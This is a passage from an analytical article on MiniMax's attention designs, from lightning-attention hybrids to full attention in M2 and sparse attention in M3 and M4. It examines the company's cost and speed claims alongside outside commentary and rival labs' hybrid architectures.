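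The hybrid design also caused problems. The training and inference code computed slightly different results for the same text, and rewards stopped rising until MiniMax computed the model's output layer at higher precision. Training became unstable when the company lengthened the training texts too quickly, so it lengthened them in four stages. Its engineers said that hybrid models may need more training steps than models with full attention, which would offset some of the saving.

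The $534,700 covers only this last stage, not the original training of MiniMax-Text-01 or the further 7.5 trillion tokens of pretraining that came before the reinforcement learning. At the same rental price, and assuming each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, the extra pretraining would have cost about $3 million, more than five times the advertised figure. Staff and failed experiments would add to the total.

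Journalists mostly treated the figure as the price of the model. Sternlicht's *Fortune* article, *China’s MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less* (2025), compared it with outside estimates of more than $100 million for GPT-4o. She sensibly warned that nobody had independently verified MiniMax's claims. But the comparison would mislead even if every number were right, because it sets the cost of one stage of training against the whole cost of another model.

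### How others judged the design

In *Linear Attention and Beyond*, a talk from March 2025, Songlin Yang, a doctoral student at MIT, listed lightning attention first among nine examples of rapid progress in the field and described MiniMax-01 as performing at GPT-4 level. Yang also spoke at a MiniMax seminar in July. According to MiniMax's (2025) summary, Yang saw hybrid attention as a balance between the limited memory of linear attention and the flexibility of full attention. This is more modest than the company's claim that its hybrid retrieves better than full attention.

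Akim Tsvigun of the cloud company Nebius said at the seminar that M1 had cut the wait for the first token from 60 seconds to four or five on inputs of 100,000 tokens. This is the most practical evidence from outside the company, but the summary doesn't name the model or system that took 60 seconds. Over an input of that length, the hybrid needs about half as much computation as the same model with full attention, so a speed-up of 12 times or more must have had other causes.

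Arjun Krishna, a researcher at the AI company Writer, was more critical, saying that models still took too long to produce the first token and lost focus over long texts. The panel called for better tests than needle-in-a-haystack. MiniMax's summary nevertheless described hybrid attention as "becoming an industry standard". The company chose the guests and wrote the summary, so the summary probably makes the reception look warmer than it was.

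*Every Attention Matters*, a paper on another hybrid design, raises a different objection, that linear attention tends to be worthwhile only beyond about 8,000 tokens, while much pretraining still uses texts of 4,000 to 8,000. In an MoE model, the experts' computation can also obscure the gain. In the count for MiniMax-Text-01, the hybrid likewise saves less than a tenth of the computation at 4,000 tokens.

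Outside the field, M1 made much less of an impression than R1 had. DeepSeek's model had cut Nvidia's share price by 17% in a day, but the shares fell by less than 0.5% in the week of M1's release. M1's million-token context window was also less distinctive by then. As Sternlicht pointed out, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the same length, and Meta advertised ten million tokens for some of its Llama models.

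## The return to full attention and the move to sparse attention

M2, which MiniMax released in October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers. Many users asked why the company had gone backwards. The company, not Yan, answered in a post on Hugging Face (MiniMax, 2025). Its explanation starts from two premises: linear and sparse attention are needed only because compute is finite, and they are worth having only if the model stays as good.

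Yan seems to have known that linear attention might fail. In *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, 李 (2026) interviewed 钟怡然 (Zhong Yiran), who led the design of MiniMax-01's network and had discussed the idea with Yan in late 2023. Zhong recalls putting the chance of success near 99% and guesses that Yan put it at about 50%. The project would take more than 80% of the company's research and development resources. MiniMax ran about 3,700 pretraining experiments before training the full model, but they did not reveal the problem that later became the main argument against the design.

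### What the tests missed

While developing MiniMax-Text-01, MiniMax relied on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and long documents. The hybrid of lightning and full attention looked as good as full attention on all of them, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several facts or steps to reach an answer.

MiniMax then built smaller tests that tracked this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But the company couldn't tell whether those tests would still predict performance in a bigger model, or whether there were other weaknesses it hadn't found. Measuring performance on hard tasks reliably also takes a lot of compute. MiniMax called this ironic, since the shortage of compute was the reason for studying efficient attention.

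This is a good reason for caution, but outsiders can't tell how large the deficit is, because neither the post nor *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives a score for the linear hybrid on multi-hop reasoning. It is also unclear whether other kinds of linear attention would have had the same problem.

The second group of reasons concerns serving the model to users:

- **Precision.** Linear attention is much more sensitive to rounding than full attention. One likely reason is that the model writes each entry in a KV cache once but updates a linear state at every token, so errors can build up.
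- **Prefix caching.** An agent sends the same instructions and files again at every step. With a KV cache, the server can reuse the entries for the repeated part and compute only what is new. A linear state mixes all earlier tokens together, so the server can resume only from points where it saved a copy. For MiniMax-Text-01, each copy would take about 147 megabytes at two bytes per number.
- **Speculative decoding.** A small draft module proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. If the model rejects some, the server can delete their entries from a KV cache, but it has to restore an earlier version of a linear state.

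MiniMax thought these problems were solvable, and Raschka likewise calls them implementation constraints rather than inherent limits. Linear attention should in theory need less compute than full attention once a sequence reaches a few thousand tokens, but the threshold was higher in practice because the software for full attention was much more mature.

### The failed trials of sliding windows

MiniMax also tried to give M2 a cheaper design by replacing some of its full attention with sliding windows. It continued pretraining on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens and varied the share of windowed attention and its placement. These are some of the results:

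| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER word extraction, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER word extraction, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB (translation into English, learned from a book in the prompt) | 60.0 | 45.0 |

After further training for practical tasks, the results were more mixed. The windowed version did better on a retail customer-service test (67.5 against 62.3) but much worse on a telecoms one (21.0 against 32.5). MiniMax concluded that the windows seriously hurt performance mainly beyond 32,000 tokens, a length that agents often exceed.

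Its explanation is that the attention heads that retrieve information from distant text form early in pretraining, and later training hardly changes them. If so, the trials may be better evidence about converting a finished model than about sliding windows. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a sliding-window hybrid that matched or beat full attention once each head had a learned "sink", which lets the head give little weight to any token. MiniMax had denied that sinks were the issue in its own trials.

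The table is also weak evidence against linear attention. In MiniMax's needle tests for MiniMax-01, the lightning hybrid had scored far above the windowed hybrids. The company published numbers for the windowed design, which was already known to be weak at retrieval, but none for the lightning design it was abandoning.

### How MiniMax Sparse Attention works

M3, released on 1 June 2026, moved away from full attention again. Its MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) searches the earlier text for relevant parts and reads only those. Lai and colleagues tested it on a model with 109 billion parameters, where each layer does the following for each token:

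1. It divides the text so far into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. A small index compares the current token with every earlier one, using its own queries and keys. Each block gets the score of its best-matching token.
3. The layer selects 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token.
4. Ordinary softmax attention runs on the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 of them.

The model's 64 query heads form four groups, and each group selects its own blocks. In a text of a million tokens, each group reads 16 of about 7,800 blocks.

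Selecting the top 16 blocks is an all-or-nothing step, so the usual training signal can't reach the index. Lai and colleagues train it separately to imitate the main attention. They average the attention weights of the heads in a group, and training minimises the index's KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) from that average. The model runs full attention for the first 40 billion tokens while the index learns, then switches to the selected blocks.

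Late conversion may have worked with MSA after failing with sliding windows because an index can learn to follow the look-up patterns a model already has, whereas a window cuts them off. The researchers took a model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens with full attention, switched it to MSA and trained it on 400 billion more. After additional training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention.

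### Selecting and compressing

Lightning attention compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), each head also multiplies its state by a fixed number γ between 0 and 1 at every new token. With γ = 0.999, text from 10,000 tokens ago keeps only about 0.005% of its original weight. Once a detail has faded or mixed with others, lightning attention can't recover it. MSA keeps all the keys and values, so a block that it skips for one token is still available for the next.

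MSA reduces how much of the cache the chip reads, but still keeps the full cache in memory. At two bytes per number, the test model's cache would take about 94 gigabytes for a million tokens, slightly more than with full attention, because the index needs its own keys. However, MSA can use much of the existing software for full attention. According to VentureBeat, this removes the obstacles with precision and prefix caching that had been disadvantages of linear attention.

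Selection can also fail when the index overlooks a relevant block or when a task needs information from the whole text. The converted model scored 45.0 on RULER's word-counting tasks, against 46.4 for full attention, and 32.5 on a set of document retrieval and ranking tasks, against 34.6. These losses are small, and the converted model did better than full attention on other retrieval tasks, but Lai and colleagues list the remaining gap in long-context retrieval as something to fix.

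MiniMax's lesson from M2 also applies to the MSA tests. The long-context tests stop at 128,000 tokens, an eighth of the length M3 accepts, and the test model is about a quarter of M3's size. On MMLU, a model trained with MSA from the start scored 67.2, against 67.0 for full attention, but the linear hybrid had also looked fine on MMLU.

### The gains at a million tokens

Two sets of figures for MSA are in circulation, and they measure different things.

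| Comparison | Reduction in computation | Reading the input | Generating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test model with MSA against the same model with full attention | 28.4 times (attention only) | 14.2 times faster | 7.6 times faster |
| M3 against M2 | 20 times (per token) | 9.7 times faster | 15.6 times faster |

The first row comes from Lai and colleagues, who measured the speeds on Nvidia's H800. In its launch post for M3, MiniMax gave the twentyfold reduction and rounded the speed-ups to "more than 9×" and "more than 15x", while VentureBeat reported the exact numbers. The first comparison is cleaner because only the attention changes. M3 and M2 differ in other ways, and a million tokens is far beyond M2's context window of 192,000.

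VentureBeat also calls the design "sub-quadratic", which is not strictly true. For a text of N tokens, Lai and colleagues count the attention operations in each layer roughly as follows:

Full attention: 2 · 64 · 128 · N²
MSA: 4 · 128 · N² + 4 · 64 · 128 · 2,048 · N

The 64 is the number of heads, the 4 in the first MSA term is the number of groups, and 128 is the size of each head. Using 128 for the index too reproduces the paper's figure of 28.4 times. The first MSA term is the index, which still compares every token with all the earlier ones and accounts for 89% of the remaining attention work at a million tokens. The saving therefore can't exceed a factor of 32, and as it nears that limit, the work grows with the square of the length, as in full attention.

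M3 probably saves less computation on attention than the test model. According to the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), it uses MSA in 57 of its 60 layers. If the other three use full attention with the same heads as the test model, they need more computation at a million tokens than the 57 sparse layers combined, and attention computation falls by a factor of about 12 overall. That is hard to reconcile with MiniMax's twentyfold reduction, unless M3's heads are arranged differently.

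The software has improved since the M2 post. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, supported MiniMax's M3.1-Flash from the day it was released in October 2026, with MSA code for both Nvidia and AMD chips (vLLM, 2026).

### M4 and the cache on SSDs

MiniMax released M4 on 3 December 2026. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active, and uses a revised design called MSA2 in all 68 layers. MSA had not solved the problem of memory capacity, which MiniMax says in its launch post had been a primary constraint on its research because so little HBM is available in China.

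In MSA2, all query heads share one set of keys and values, and the index works in compressed form. The KV cache uses a quarter as much memory per token as in the previous version. MiniMax reports that throughput rose by a factor of 4.48 for reading and eight for generating.

A companion system, MFlashKV, moves most of the cache out of HBM and onto SSDs, the much cheaper drives used for storage in ordinary computers. This would be far too slow with full attention, which reads the whole cache for every new token. A selective design reads much less. In the MSA test model, a layer at the millionth token reads about 4 megabytes of keys and values instead of 2 gigabytes. M4 also predicts which blocks it will need two layers ahead, so the chip can load them while it is still computing. The index and the most frequently used blocks stay in HBM.

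MiniMax published the code for MFlashKV on 8 December. *MiniMax 开源 MFlashKV* (杨, 2026) reports that the company found M4 took as long to generate each token with the SSDs as with everything in fast memory, and that using Chinese-made SSDs cut the cost by about 99.4%. That percentage presumably refers to the cost of storing the cache, not the whole cost of serving the model.

The most striking claim in the launch post is that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip has three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has half the memory capacity and 13% of the computing power. The conditions matter a good deal:

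- The figure is for generating text at 100 tokens per second for each user, and it counts output per chip.
- The models differ as well as the chips.
- MiniMax supplied the figures for M4, but took those for Kimi from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

The comparison therefore supports MiniMax's argument that a model designed around scarce memory can do well on a weaker chip. It doesn't show that Huawei's chip is better than Nvidia's, because separating the model's effect from the chip's would require running M4 on both. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) describes the result more modestly, as equal to rival models on the GB300 at 1,589 tokens per second per chip, or about 16 users at 100 tokens per second each. The gap between "three times" and "equal" may come from comparing M4 with different rivals.

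M4 is more expensive than MiniMax's earlier models. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) lists prices of $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, which are four times and nearly three times those of MiniMax-Text-01. Input that the server has already cached costs $0.05 per million tokens, a sixteenth of the normal rate, so prefix caching can save anyone running agents a lot of money. Investors liked the model at first, and MiniMax's shares rose by more than 45% at one point on 4 December before giving up much of the gain.

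### Yan's account of M3 and M4

Yan spoke about both models on 6 December, at MiniMax's partner day in Shanghai. He said the company had done M3 "very badly" because only one department was working on language models at the time. For M4, the whole company worked on them. M3's scores suggest a modest advance. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, M3 scored 59.0%, against 56.2% for M2.7, though it has more than twice as many active parameters.

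This explanation is about organisation, not sparse attention. MiniMax's decision to use sparse attention in every layer of M4 also suggests the company was satisfied with it. Yan said work on M4's design had begun a year earlier, about six months before M3 came out, so the new model was not simply a reaction to M3's failure.

His main claim about efficiency was that extreme efficiency not only saves money but is a precondition for continuing to advance the frontier, according to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026). He called M4 probably the best model in China but said that internally it had earned perhaps 50 points. He also repeated an idea from his 2024 remarks, that a faster model benefits more over time.

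MiniMax's use of reinforcement learning partly supports the claim. The company says that reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30–40% of its research compute, so faster inference lets it do much more of both. According to the *Securities Times*, Yan said that reinforcement learning used only 20% of the company's compute and that he wanted to raise this to 50% for the next model. The launch post instead says that it used 20% as much compute as pretraining, which is a smaller amount. "Precondition" is a fair word for a laboratory as short of chips as MiniMax, though a richer one could do the same amount of training by buying more hardware.

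### The laboratories that kept linear attention

Other laboratories took up linear hybrids just as MiniMax was leaving them. Moonshot published its own design, Kimi Linear, in October 2025, the month of M2's release. 李 describes several models from 2026 that combine linear attention with sparse attention:

| Model | Linear part | Sparse part |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-SALA (February) | Lightning attention | Sparse attention |
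| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August) | Gated DeltaNet, three layers in four | Qwen Sparse Attention, one layer in four |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi's linear attention, 34 of 45 layers | A version of DeepSeek's sparse attention, 11 of 45 layers |

The first of these uses lightning attention, the kind that MiniMax gave up. All three use sparse attention for the exact look-ups that MiniMax-01 did with full attention. This removes the main limit on how much computation MiniMax-01 could save, since its ten full attention layers did most of the computation on very long texts. Qwen's version also averages the index keys over small groups of tokens before comparing them, which shrinks the search that takes up most of MSA's computation at a million tokens.

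李 argues that MiniMax chose full attention for M2 to guard against unknown weaknesses, and that agents then made it require too much compute. The second claim is less convincing, because MiniMax had already designed M2 for agents and gave their needs as a reason to reject sliding windows. By M3, however, the context window had grown about fivefold, and a method that used less compute had passed MiniMax's tests.

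Other companies' adoption of linear attention shows that they think it is good enough, but not that it matches full attention on the reasoning tasks where MiniMax found it weaker. At least two of the three models are also "Flash" versions, a label companies usually give to faster and cheaper models, where a small loss of quality matters less.

Controlled tests give linear attention some support. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026), from a group led by 邱锡鹏 (Qiu Xipeng) at Fudan University, compares hybrids at four sizes. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心, linear hybrids did better than sliding-window ones after training on texts of 32,000 tokens, while the windowed models did better on texts longer than any they had trained on. With larger windows and a different training loss, the windowed models nearly caught up. Limiting how far back the linear layers could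 reach helped the linear hybrids with longer texts. With this change, one model trained on texts of 4,000 tokens found a planted sentence every time in texts of 64,000.

These linear layers are more advanced than MiniMax's because they adjust how quickly they forget according to the text, while MiniMax's forget at a fixed rate. MiniMax's problems may therefore reflect the limits of an early form of linear attention more than those of linear attention in general. But the largest model in the Fudan tests has 3 billion parameters, and MiniMax's hybrids had also looked fine at small sizes.
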